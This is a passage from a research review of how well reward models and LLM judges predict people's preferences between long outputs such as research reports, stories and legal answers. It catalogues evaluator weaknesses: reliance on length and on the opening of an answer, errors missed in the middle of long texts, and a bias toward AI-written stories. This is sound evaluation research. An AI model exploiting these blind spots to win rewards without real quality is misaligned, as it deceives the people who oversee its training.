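The full embedding also misses most of what the features miss, since using all 1,536 of its numbers closes only about a third of the average gap between the features and the reward model. Closing the rest seems to require a closer reading of the text, and Movva and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining gap depends on whether an answer is correct for the request. They had already removed questions with objectively right answers, such as maths and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. The study is therefore good evidence that a few weighted qualities can account for preferences about style, tone and content, but little evidence about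 detecting errors, which judging a research report also requires.

If 32 known qualities were also enough to account for people's preferences between reports, learning their weights would take about 3,200 comparisons of 3,000-word reports by the earlier estimate, or 1,300 hours of reading, which a developer could easily afford.

The features also partly match the reasons people give. In Community Alignment, where some annotators explained their choices, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four random inactive features.

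### Preferences as written principles

Constitutional AI is a method in which a language model judges outputs by a written list of principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from people's choices and looks for a list of principles that would reproduce them. Given each pair of outputs and the choice between them, a language model proposes principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and has a language model apply it to the pairs. It then ranks the principles by how many choices they predict correctly minus how many they predict incorrectly, leaving out any that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs.

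A language model then judges new pairs using the finished list of principles. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers with four human judgements per pair, this did no better than asking GPT-4o to pick the better answer without principles. GPT-4o already agreed with people often enough that the principles could add little.

Findeis and colleagues therefore tried a harder test, reversing every label. GPT-4o's unaided verdicts matched 27% of the labels, but with principles learned from 65 pairs, it matched 66% of the labels on new pairs. With 324 pairs, the principles raised agreement from 34% to 61%. So a short list can redirect a judge using very little data. But reversing GPT-4o's unaided verdicts would have matched about 73% and 66% of the labels, respectively, so the lists lost some of what the model had already learned about good answers.

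A principle can predict people's choices without being the reason for them. One principle, to select answers that are "overly lengthy" and lack brevity, matched 57% of choices on Chatbot Arena, although few people can have chosen an answer because it was too long. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several different lists of principles may fit the same data equally well.

Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking each method's top ten qualities from each dataset. Of their own 50 features, 43 helped predict people's choices to a statistically significant degree, compared with 28 of the 50 written principles. The principles tended to be more general, and they did not capture the strong preference for headings and lists on Chatbot Arena.

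### Nine criteria for explanatory answers

Jahan and colleagues used nine criteria, chosen in advance, to score answers to questions that need an explanation. They then fitted a logistic regression to the score differences between the two answers in each pair. The regression picked the preferred answer in 68.3% of test pairs. GPT-4o, which read both answers in full, picked it in 69.4%, or 69.8% when also given definitions of the nine criteria. With at most about 1,400 test pairs, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

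| Criterion | Weight | What produced the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence | 0.59 | language model |
| Completeness | 0.41 | language model |
| Relevance | −0.31 | language model |
| Conciseness | 0.17 | a measure of word density |
| Use of examples | 0.12 | language model |
| Fluency | 0.09 | language model |
| Factuality | 0.05 | language model checking individual claims |
| Specificity | 0.04 | small trained classifier |
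| Grammar | −0.04 | grammar checker |

If two answers are otherwise equal, a one-point advantage on a five-point coherence scale raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 64%. Going from the worst possible factuality score to the best raises it to 55% at most.

Readers may care about facts more than the low weight on factuality suggests. They may not have checked the facts, as in the earlier example where only a quarter of annotators noticed a contradiction. Errors in the automatic factuality scores would also pull the weight towards zero.

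The negative weight on relevance is also odd. Jahan and colleagues suggest that overly detailed answers score well on relevance but lose to other answers. Another possibility is that the relevance, coherence and completeness scores overlap, since the same kind of language-model prompt produced all three. When scores mostly rise and fall together, a regression can give one a negative weight to offset the others.

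About 70% of the 5,074 pairs behind these results come from forum votes. The dataset uses only pairs in which the answer with more votes was posted later, so it didn't win just by having more time to collect votes. But voters don't compare two answers side by side, and they may be voting for a joke or an opinion they share. Vote totals also don't show how often voters agree on which answer is better, so we can't tell how close 69% is to the highest possible accuracy.

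Language models produced six of the nine scores, so the regression isn't really an alternative to using a language model as a judge. The language models detected most of the qualities, and nine weights were enough to combine the scores. Ideally, reports could be judged the same way, provided that language models can detect the relevant qualities in them.

### How many weightings does a population need?

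People may care about the same few qualities but weigh them differently. Reward factorisation assumes that each person's score is a mixture of a few basic scores that everyone shares. In the version that Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, introduced, the score that person $u$ gives to output $y$ for request $x$ is

$$r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)^\top V w_u$$

Here $e(x, y)$ is a list of 4,096 numbers that a pretrained reward model computes from the request and the output. Each of the $K$ columns of $V$ is a direction, meaning a set of weights on those numbers, and gives one basic score. The $K$ numbers in $w_u$ measure how much person $u$ cares about each basic score. If $K$ is small, a few comparisons might be enough to learn a new person's preferences.

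Bose and colleagues' result on PRISM is unreliable because of a bug in the released code. They reported 71.0% accuracy for new people, with about four examples from each, compared with 61.0% for a single score shared by everyone. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that the code formatted preferred answers as plain text but rejected answers as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred answer from the punctuation. When they fixed this, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. They report that correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicates that the bug affected the published accuracies.

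Eldagla and colleagues then split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part:

$$w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$$

They fitted this model to 200 people from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each. Accuracy stayed at about 67% as the number of directions rose from one to twenty, compared with 64% for the pretrained reward model. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. For 60 new people, accuracy was 66.6% with the shared weights alone. Adding personal weights lowered it to 65.4% when they were learned from five pairs, and to 66.1% when they were learned from 50. Personal weights gave no reliable benefit on PRISM either, though PRISM has far fewer pairs per person.

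The method can find personal differences when they are large. On simulated people with opposing tastes, personal weights reached 91% accuracy, while shared weights reached 52%. When the researchers added an artificial split to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Eldagla and colleagues caution that real differences could be weaker or take a form the method can't represent.

A single direction weights all 4,096 numbers at once, so it can combine clarity, tone, accuracy and any other qualities those numbers capture. The number of directions is therefore a measure of how many different weightings the population has, not how many qualities each weighting involves. Movva and colleagues' results suggest that a few qualities explain much of what people choose, and Eldagla and colleagues' results suggest that people in these datasets weigh qualities similarly enough for one set of weights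 to predict their choices nearly as well as several sets would.

Movva and colleagues found that annotators in Community Alignment disagreed most about whether responses should use paragraphs or lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning only this quality's weight separately for each annotator, from up to 16 of their conversations, improved AUC by about 0.01. This probably worked where Eldagla and colleagues' more general method failed because it targeted one specific difference.

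Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) got more encouraging results with a similar formula in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. Using more than six basic scores improved accuracy little. But language models simulating users supplied much of the data, and each new user gave only 40 answers, which may have been too few to fit more scores. In a test with 28 volunteers, the researchers learned each person's weights from 15 comparisons and used them to tailor GPT-4o's answers. Volunteers preferred the tailored answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. The test didn't include answers tailored to other people, so some of the improvement may come from changes that most people would like.

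### The same quality, different weights

The weight people give each quality varies much more between datasets than between people in the same dataset. Movva and colleagues had a language model mark 12 general qualities in 10,000 pairs of answers from each of five datasets. Making a flippant joke instead of giving advice helped an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in Anthropic's data. An informal tone was popular on Chatbot Arena but the most unpopular quality in PRISM. Reddit users liked answers that took a critical stance, while annotators in Community Alignment disliked them. Direct answers and structured formatting were more consistently popular.

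Eldagla and colleagues found that, on Community Alignment, weights learned from that dataset were right 70.5% of the time in one fit, compared with 63.6% for the pretrained reward model. Weights learned from PRISM were right only 59.8% of the time, so using the pretrained model would have been better than learning weights from PRISM.

Choosing better qualities might reduce the problem. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowers an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, even though three quarters of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. In one example, a person asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer told them to rent or buy second-hand to protect the environment. They probably minded the change of subject more than the environmentalism. A weight on "raises something the user didn't ask about" might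 carry over to other datasets much better than a weight on sustainability. But detecting that quality requires comparing the answer with the request, and Movva and colleagues' features come from the answers alone.

### Simple preferences or shallow cues?

A short list of qualities could also predict choices well because annotators, or the models that learn from them, rely on whatever is easiest to see. Length is the classic example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained early 7-billion-parameter language models with either an ordinary learned reward or a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. Language models simulating human judges then compared the trained models' answers with those of the model before training.

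| Dataset | Average answer | Win rate with learned reward | Win rate with length-only reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web questions | 169 tokens | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 236 tokens | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations | 45 tokens | 63% | 64% |

The simulated judges may have favoured long answers, but that can't explain the whole result. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model produced win rates of only 48%, 57% and 52%, although those answers were often longer. The length-only training also kept the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. Singhal and colleagues think this penalty led the model to write more descriptive answers instead of padding. More worryingly, the accuracy of the reward model for web questions, which learned from human labels, fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing, when they balanced its training pairs by length.

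Length doesn't explain the newer results as easily. Eldagla and colleagues found that always choosing the answer with more words would match people's preferences only 50.8% of the time on Community Alignment, and Movva and colleagues' estimates of how much each feature matters adjust for length.

Other shortcuts are possible. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on only the beginning of each answer and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. The last row of the table uses comments written by people, and the other rows use mostly AI-written answers.

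| Training data | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 55.6% |
| Forum comments | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 67.1% |

One innocent explanation is that an answer's quality is much the same throughout, so the first half is a fair sample and the reward model loses little by not seeing the rest. A teacher can often guess an essay's mark from the opening pages for the same reason.

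That explanation fails for qualities that depend on the whole text. In the earlier example of a report with 20 sections, any of the 190 pairs of sections could contradict each other, but only 45 of those pairs are within the first ten sections. If a reward model were trained only on first halves, its training data would exclude the other 145 pairs. If that model still did as well as one trained on full reports, this would suggest that the labels contain little information about such contradictions, or that the reward model can't use it.

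Including the request also improves the predictions only slightly. When Movva and colleagues added it to the embeddings, average AUC rose from 0.717 to at most 0.726. They suggest this is because answers often repeat the important details of a request. Still, someone who hasn't seen the question can judge a report's style and structure but not whether it answers the question well.

### Texts of a thousand words or more

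None of these studies reports a separate result for texts longer than a thousand words. Movva and colleagues removed conversations longer than 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words), which made up less than 1% of their data. Jahan and colleagues call an answer long-form if it has several sentences. The work on reward factorisation used chatbot answers and short summaries, and answers in each of Singhal and colleagues' datasets averaged under 250 tokens. Some of the chat data may include longer answers, but too few to affect the averages much.

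The closest evidence on reports is less favourable. In the study of report sections by Jiang, Ramos and colleagues, a weighted sum of five automatic scores correlated at 0.58 with people's ratings, so it accounted for only about a third of the variation. That could mean that a few qualities can't account for people's preferences over reports, but it could equally mean that the five scores measured the wrong qualities or measured them badly.

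Movva and colleagues expect that very long answers may need more than four active features per pair, because they can differ in more ways. This needn't make the weights much harder to learn, since the number of comparisons needed depends mainly on the total number of features. Finding the features could be the bigger problem, because the embedding has 1,536 numbers whether it represents a two-line reply or a twenty-section report. One false claim in a long report would probably barely change it.

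Researchers could use existing data to test whether a few qualities account for experts' preferences between research reports. Fitting 32 weights should take about 3,200 labelled pairs, and Lv and colleagues' experts labelled more than that. If a short list of qualities predicted their choices as well as the best model in that study, the weighting that such models learn would be compact for reports too. To find out why that model still falls well short of the estimated accuracy ceiling, people would have to score the reports on those qualities themselves. If their scores predicted the experts' choices much better than automatic scores did, the main obstacle would be detecting the qualities.

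## How accurate are reward models and LLM judges on long outputs?

Published accuracy figures for judges of long texts range from below 40% to nearly 87%. Much of that variation comes from differences in how the studies chose outputs, made labels and counted ties. When comparing research reports, the best judges pick the one experts preferred about two thirds of the time.

Chen and colleagues built LongJudgeBench, the test with the longest outputs, from six datasets. Its outputs average 9,250 tokens. Seven language models acted as judges, one both with and without a reasoning mode. An unaided judge gets only the request and one or more outputs, and returns a score, a choice or a ranking. Adding rubrics or reference answers improves some results and worsens others. The table shows how often the unaided judges matched the experts.

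| Task | Median output | Lowest | Average | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research reports in Chinese (DeepResearch Bench) | 9,600 tokens | 38% | 55% | 64% |
| Research reports in Chinese and English | 9,600 tokens | 35% | 42% | 51% |
| Scientific surveys, structure | 35,900 tokens | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Scientific surveys, content | 35,900 tokens | 28% | 58% | 78% |
| Creative writing | 2,200 tokens | 51% | 58% | 64% |
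| Clinical reviews, insight | 4,500 tokens | 41% | 52% | 57% |
| Whether a worked answer is correct | 1,700 tokens | 40% | 55% | 71% |

The last row measures correctness rather than preference, since each worked answer is either right or wrong. The figures in the clinical row come from only 90 comparisons, so they could easily be off by five points. For the second set of reports, Chen and colleagues asked the experts to score logical structure, presentation and bias without checking every fact, so a judge could match their scores perfectly and still miss a false claim.

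### What would guessing score?

Chen and colleagues count a verdict as correct only if it matches the experts' exactly, including ties, so 50% is the wrong baseline for the 42% average. On both sets of research reports, the judges scored each report separately, and a judge that gave two reports the same score was wrong if the experts scored them differently. Among such pairs, a judge that gave equal scores to 40% and guessed on the rest would be right only 30% of the time. Refusals and texts too long for the judge to process also count as errors.

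The rank correlations in the study make it possible to estimate how often a judge tied. Let $C$ be the share of pairs it got right and $D$ the share on which it picked the wrong report, with ties making up the rest. If the experts' scores never tie, Kendall's rank correlation is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{C + D}}$$

On the Chinese reports, GPT-4o-mini had an accuracy of 38.3% and a correlation of 0.228. Solving for $D$ gives about 21%, so it gave both reports the same score on roughly 41% of pairs and was right on about 65% of the others. By the same calculation, GPT-5.2 was right about 61% of the time when it picked a winner and Qwen3-Max about 67%, although their raw accuracies were 47% and 55%. These figures are approximate because Chen and colleagues averaged the correlations over questions. They suggest the judges differed more in how often they gave two reports the same score than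 in how well they could tell reports apart.

For creative writing, the judges saw both outputs together, and their verdicts often depended on the order. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reversed its choice on 62% of pairs when the order was swapped. Chen and colleagues average over both orders, so each of those pairs counts as half right. The model's overall accuracy of 58% therefore implies that it was right on about 72% of the pairs where its choice held. Kimi-K2.6 was more consistent, reversing only 11% of its choices, but it was right on just 57% of the rest.

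### Does accuracy fall as outputs get longer?

The judges that Chen and colleagues tested did worse on longer outputs in only three of the six datasets. The two sets of research reports have almost the same median length, yet accuracy fell steadily with length in one and peaked in the second-shortest quarter in the other. Accuracy on clinical reviews showed no clear pattern.

Accuracy also fell on scientific surveys, but length may not be the reason. Each topic has four surveys: one written by people (averaging 23,000 tokens), two from elaborate automated systems (42,000 and 47,000), and one from a simple baseline (2,200). Pairs that include the baseline average about 13,000 to 25,000 tokens per survey, while the other pairs average 33,000 to 45,000. The shorter half of the comparisons is therefore mostly pairs with the baseline, which is probably the easiest survey to tell from the others.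 The longest comparisons are between the two elaborate systems.

Individual failures show more clearly what goes wrong. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation was uncertain. The 12,000-token report was mostly about general software syntax and had only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Experts gave it 5.87 out of 10, while Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26. In another case, Qwen3-Max gave 8.85 to a report that had confused two similarly named technologies, and experts gave it 5.37. Qwen3-Max failed to detect that these reports didn't answer the question, although answering the question is surely one of its criteria.

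*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He et al., 2026) tested more than 20 reward models and LLM judges on somewhat shorter texts. The preferred answers average 3,200 tokens, though some have only 200. The models pick the best of four answers in four of the five categories and the better of two in the fifth, mathematical reasoning, so guessing would score about 32% overall. A classifier reward model with 3 billion parameters scored highest, at 74.9%. Its lead depends on one category, open-ended questions, where it scored 87.5% and nearly all the other models scored between 46% and 61%.

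Huang, He and colleagues' results give little support for their conclusion that reward models are much worse at judging long texts than general texts. The 22 models in their main results also have scores on RewardBench 2, which has shorter answers but, like their test, mostly asks for the best of four. On average, the models scored only 1.5 points lower on the long answers, and seven scored higher. Many of the same models score 85% to 95% on the original RewardBench, but that test uses pairs, so guessing gets 50%. The questions in the two newer tests differ in more than length, so easier questions in the long-answer test could be offsetting a real effect of length.

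The labels are also a problem because no person judged the answers. GPT-4o wrote criteria for each request and scored the answers against them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then had to prefer the chosen answer to each of the three others. For mathematics, the labels depend on whether the solution is correct. Chen and colleagues object that this is circular, since models may score well by sharing the labellers' biases. Even GPT-4o, when it chose directly among the four answers, agreed with the label only 47% to 60% of the time, depending on the category. The labels evidently depend a good deal on the criteria and the procedure as well as on the answers.

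### Finding a planted error

The same study includes an experiment that isolates detection. Huang, He and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 write answers to 100 requests at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They made paired versions of each answer, one with a false statement inserted and the other with a similar true statement in the same place. Other pairs contrasted a harmful statement with a harmless one. Each answer had one insertion point per thousand tokens, which gave 7,200 pairs in total. The versions in each pair differ only in the inserted statement, so differences in style or coverage can't affect the choice.

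GPT-4o did fairly well on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally worse on longer ones. It also missed more errors in the middle of an answer than at the beginning or end. The other model, a classifier reward model with 8 billion parameters, was hardly affected by length but did best when the error came near the end. Huang, He and colleagues suggest that it may learn to rely on the later part of a text because both texts in a training pair begin with the same request and differ only afterwards.

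This is the most direct evidence that length can make a flaw harder to detect without making it less important. But both models date from 2024, and language models have since become much better at using long texts. Repeating the experiment with current judges would take little work because it needs no preference labels.

### Creative writing

Reward models and LLM judges struggle to pick the better text even when neither text has serious errors. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested them on WritingPreferenceBench, which contains 1,800 pairs of stories, poems, speeches and other texts in English and Chinese. The benchmark excludes texts with serious grammatical or factual errors and avoids pairs with large differences in length. Trained annotators scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3 for creative quality, and the scores in each pair had to differ by at least one point.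 Four classifier reward models picked the preferred text only 52.7% of the time on average, and 14 LLM judges averaged 53.9%.

Ying and colleagues infer that reward models mostly learn to detect objective errors and don't recognise originality or style. The average hides some variation, because one classifier reached 62.6% in English, well above chance on 1,200 pairs. Two other classifiers have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, so one set of results is probably a copying mistake. Ying and colleagues also emphasise large differences between genres, such as a model that scored 18% on Chinese poetry. But most of the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that there were only 11 comparisons and the model got two right.

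The study's best-known figure, 81.8% accuracy for reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing, comes from one model in one language. The same model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and two others of the same type scored between 50% and 63%. General-purpose models with a reasoning mode were no more accurate than those without one.

Chen and colleagues took the creative-writing part of LongJudgeBench from this dataset and found accuracies of 51% to 64%. These results are closer to the original study's than they first appear, because Chen and colleagues tested only general-purpose judges, which had scored between 42% and 69% in the original study. They didn't test the model that had reached 81.8%.

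That model's 82% accuracy matters because no predictor could reach it if the labels were mostly noise. If the result holds up, the accuracy ceiling for the English pairs is at least about 82%, and the other models fall short because they haven't learned the annotators' preferences. But the model may instead have picked up a hidden cue. Length may still carry some information, since the preferred English texts varied three times as much in length as the rejected ones. The same training method also helped the other two models far less, and nobody has explained why.

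In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) got better results with much more training data. They paired stories from a Reddit forum where people respond to writing prompts, and counted a story as preferred if it had substantially more votes despite being posted later. They also balanced the pairs so that longer stories won half the time. The stories average 550 words, so most are shorter than the long-form outputs discussed here. On 2,480 held-out pairs, the best unaided judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was right 73% of the time. Reward models trained on about 44,000 other pairs reached 78%. When the reward models wrote out their reasoning first, accuracy fell to 72%, the opposite of what Ying and colleagues concluded.

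Careful selection of the training data mattered more than its quantity. A small reward model levelled off at around 65% accuracy when trained on 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to posting time, and at around 70% when trained on about a million pairs that took posting time into account but weren't balanced by length. It did better than both when trained on the 44,000 selected pairs.

The trained model did worse on new stories. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst of each set. Crowd workers preferred the story it rated best 57% of the time and the one it rated worst 41%. If the scores are accurate, the best and worst of 64 should be easy to tell apart. But stories by two similar models may differ so little that readers have no firm preference, and the study doesn't report how often readers agreed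 with each other.

LLM judges also favour AI-written stories more strongly than human readers do. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human readers and an LLM judge rated stories by people and by language models without being told who wrote them. The human readers saw significant differences on only two of 11 qualities, both in favour of the AI stories, while the LLM judge strongly preferred the AI stories overall. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found the same bias in existing reward models. In its test, models pick the best of four stories, and their choices are compared with labels that four language models produced and people checked. Several classifier reward models scored below 25%, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4o scored highest among existing models at 66.3%, and a model trained on about 100,000 story pairs reached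 75.0%.

### Legal work

Claude Opus 4.7 achieved the highest accuracy, judging 86.9% of pairs correctly on the legal benchmark by Huang and colleagues, where GPT-5.5 reached 83.7%. These scores are much higher than any on research reports, but the legal task is easier in several ways. A filter kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality, most requests had a definite reference answer, and the answers average fewer than 700 tokens. GPT-5.2 scored 80.5% on these legal pairs but averaged only 46% on LongJudgeBench, which kept close pairs of research reports and counted exact ties.

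Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest on legal knowledge, at 91.8%. It scored 82.7% on legal writing, which had the longest answers, at around 1,000 tokens. But it scored even lower, 81.4%, on extracting information from legal documents, where the answers were shorter. All the requests concern Chinese law, so the results may not carry over to other legal systems.

Training on legal preferences helped little. Qwen3-8B judged 75.7% of pairs correctly when only prompted. After training on about 39,000 legal pairs, it reached 79.0% as an LLM judge but fell to 73.0% as a classifier reward model. Training on story preferences helped much more. In the study by Fein and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right on 58% of pairs when only prompted and 78% after training on a similar number of pairs.

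One explanation is that predicting votes on short stories mostly requires learning what the forum's readers like, which a model can learn from preference pairs. To judge a legal answer, a model has to detect whether the law and the facts are right, and a label that only marks the preferred answer doesn't supply the legal knowledge it lacks. The comparison is loose, because the legal model's training labels came from GPT-5.2 and most of its data came from exams. But it fits the idea that preference labels are better at teaching a model how much weight to give each quality than how to detect whether an answer has it.

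### When the source is long and the answer is short

Some studies described as long-form or long-context examine a different problem, in which a judge checks a short answer against a long source. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gave judges source material of up to 128,000 tokens. Below 1,000 tokens, most judges did well, and one was right almost every time on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, all four judges tested scored below 50%.

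Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the low scores must have had a cause other than judges failing to see a difference. Tang and colleagues found that judges given long inputs often failed to follow the required answer format or gave a verdict that contradicted their own explanation. One model scored 0% at the greatest length. The labels came from automatic metrics such as ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference text, so some verdicts counted as errors may be reasonable preferences.

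Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *OpenGenAlign*, used answers to questions about web pages, restaurant descriptions and news summaries. Existing reward models were right on 73% to 78% of pairs, and one trained for the task reached 86%. The labels came from OpenAI's o3, which matched the majority vote of three journalism graduates on 81% of a sample. If the trained model's errors were unrelated to o3's, it would match the human majority only about 72% of the time:

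$$0.86 \times 0.81 + 0.14 \times 0.19 \approx 0.72$$

It would do better than this if its errors tended to coincide with o3's.

To judge a research report properly, a judge has to read a long report and check it against long source material. The unaided judges in LongJudgeBench received no sources, so they couldn't check whether a citation supported its claim. Their scores are weak evidence of how well they would check citations if they had the sources.

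### Have newer judges improved?

Newer models are clearly more accurate on the legal pairs. GPT-4o was right on 74.6%, GPT-4.1 on 79.0%, GPT-5.2 on 80.5% and GPT-5.5 on 83.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 improved on Opus 4.5 by about two points. On LongJudgeBench, however, GPT-5.2 did worse on average than much smaller models, partly because it produced so many ties.

*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with experts on research reports, and GPT-5.5 seems to be the newest judge tested this way. Fifty people with graduate training, mostly in computer science, each compared two AI-written reports, with five people for each of ten pairs. GPT-5.5 matched 68% of their individual choices, while they matched one another 58% of the time. By the formula given earlier, that level of agreement limits a judge's accuracy to at most 70%, so GPT-5.5 would be close to the best possible score.

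With only ten pairs, GPT-5.5's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and the 58% is just as uncertain. Still, the result shows why interpreting a judge's accuracy requires knowing how often people agree. A score of 68% would leave considerable room for improvement on the reports Lv and colleagues studied, where experts agreed 71.4% of the time, but hardly any on the reports here.

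### Accuracy by type of task

The table gives the best result for each kind of task. LLM judges here are general-purpose models given no rubrics or reference answers, and reward models are models trained on preferences. "Guessing" assumes the judge never calls a tie, except in the study by Hwang and colleagues, where ties were one of three possible results. A dash means the study gives no figure.

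| Task and source | Best LLM judge | Best reward model | Guessing | Who made the labels | Human agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research reports in Chinese (Chen and colleagues) | 64% | – | 50% | 3 experts | 68% |
| Research reports on many subjects (Lv and colleagues) | – | 66% | 50% | 3 experts | 71% |
| Computer science reports (Hwang and colleagues) | 65% | – | about 33% | experts | 55% |
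| AI-written research reports (*The Alien Space of Science*) | 68% | – | 50% | 5 experts | 58% |
| Content of scientific surveys (Chen and colleagues) | 78% | – | 50% | 2 experts | – |
| Insight in clinical reviews (Chen and colleagues) | 57% | – | 50% | 8 graduate students | – |
| Creative writing in English (Ying and colleagues) | 69% | 82% | 50% | trained annotators | – |
| Short Reddit stories (Fein and colleagues) | 73% | 78% | 50% | forum votes | – |
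| Best of four stories (Xia and colleagues) | 66% | 75% | 25% | language models, checked by people | – |
| Mixed long answers (Huang, He and colleagues) | 75% | 75% | about 32% | language models, or rules for mathematics | – |
| Chinese legal tasks (Huang and colleagues) | 87% | 79% | 50% | rules or a language model, checked by people | 79% |
| Short answers from long sources (Zhang and colleagues) | – | 86% | 50% | o3 | 81% between o3 and people |

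## Does it help to split a judgement into parts?

Someone who can't tell which of two 3,000-word reports is better may still be able to judge whether each one answers the question, or whether a particular citation supports its claim. Researchers have tried several ways of replacing one hard judgement with easier ones. A rubric lists what to look for and how much each item counts, so it mainly helps with weighting. A reference answer or a search tool gives the judge facts to check against, so it mainly helps with detection. The largest gains so far have come from improving detection, but mostly on tasks where somebody already has the answer or the source document.

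### Assistants that check one thing each

The most ambitious proposal is recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues described in 2018. A developer first trains assistants on simple jobs that a person can judge unaided. The assistants then help the person judge a harder job. The developer uses those judgements to train a more capable system, which can help the person judge still harder jobs.

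Assistants could help a person judge a fantasy novel by summarising the plot, tracing how the characters develop, checking the grammar and assessing the flow of the prose. Each job is easier than writing a novel because it covers one aspect and produces much less text. Some of these jobs make flaws easier to find, since a reader can spot a contradiction between chapters 2 and 20 more easily in a four-page summary than in the full novel.

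The parts have to cover everything that matters. If nobody checks whether a novel's ending makes sense, training won't push the system to write a sensible one. Leike and colleagues suggest having one system propose how to split the judgement and another look for what the split omits. They leave open whether errors accumulate from one round to the next. For example, a faulty plot summary might lead a person to reward a faulty novel.

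How the judgement is split also matters. In the earlier example of a 20-section report, the spending in two sections adds up to more than the budget set in a third. If 20 assistants each check one section, every section passes. The overspend is easy to see when one assistant copies all the figures into a table, but somebody has to think of checking the budget first.

### A rubric for each request

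Lv and colleagues built a system that writes a separate rubric for each research report request. A language model reads the request, but no reports, and lists about 13 criteria on average. Each criterion has a one-sentence description and a weight, from 1 to 5 for something a good report should have and −1 or −2 for an error. For a report on common network failures, one criterion is that the report gives concrete troubleshooting steps (weight 4). Another is that it contains technical errors that may mislead readers (weight −2).

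A second language model rates from 1 to 10 how well a report matches each description. With the ratings $v_k$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and the weights $w_k$, the report's score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Reinforcement learning trains the generator on the experts' preference pairs. For each request, the generator writes eight rubrics, and the scoring model applies each of them to both reports. A rubric earns +1 if the experts' preferred report gets the higher score and −1 if it doesn't. A language model can add as many as 4 points for how sensible the rubric looks, and a rubric in the wrong format loses a point. Training makes the generator more likely to write rubrics like those that earned above-average points for their request.

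The generator gets no labels showing which criteria are right. The preference reward depends only on which report gets the higher total score, so a rubric can earn it even if it includes criteria that mattered to no expert.

The table shows how often each method picked the report that most experts preferred, on pairs held out from training. The trained generators are versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

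| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| One general rubric, written by people, for every report | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 comparing the two reports directly | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 scoring each report separately | 60.3% |
| Rubrics that GPT-5 wrote for each request | 60.8% |
| Generator trained to imitate GPT-5's rubrics | 59.6% |
| Generator trained only on how sensible its rubrics look | 61.5% |
| Generator trained on preferences, without that reward | 64.8% |
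| Generator trained on both | 65.7% |

With about 565 test pairs, chance could move any of these figures by up to four points. Still, splitting the judgement seems to have done little by itself. GPT-5 was only half a point more accurate with its own rubrics than without any, and most of the later improvement came from training on the experts' choices. Lv and colleagues didn't train an ordinary reward model on the same pairs, so we don't know whether the rubric was necessary for that improvement.

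The network-failure rubric also has odd weights. They add up to 29, so a report full of misleading technical errors loses 2/29, or about 0.07. It would lose the same amount for not sorting the failures into categories, and twice as much for leaving out troubleshooting steps. The generator's instructions cap the penalty for an error at 2. The generator couldn't have learned much about errors from the preference pairs anyway, because Lv and colleagues had removed reports with evident factual errors before the experts saw them. The scoring model isn't given any sources either, so it can recognise a technical error only if it already has the correct information.

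Lv and colleagues then used the rubric scores to train Tongyi-DeepResearch, an open research system. Its overall score on DeepResearch Bench rose from 41.8 to 49.3, close to the 49.7 of Google's commercial system. Training with GPT-5's rubrics raised it only to 43.4, and training with the general rubric to 42.9. This is a large effect, given that the generator's rubrics were only five points more accurate than GPT-5's. But the benchmark's judge was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored comprehensiveness, depth, instruction following and readability, not factual accuracy. Lv and colleagues did not ask experts whether they preferred the new reports.

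### What helps an existing judge?

Chen and colleagues gave the judges in LongJudgeBench a rubric, a reference such as an expert-written report, or both. The table shows the judges' average accuracy on each task.

| Task | Unaided | Rubric | Reference | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
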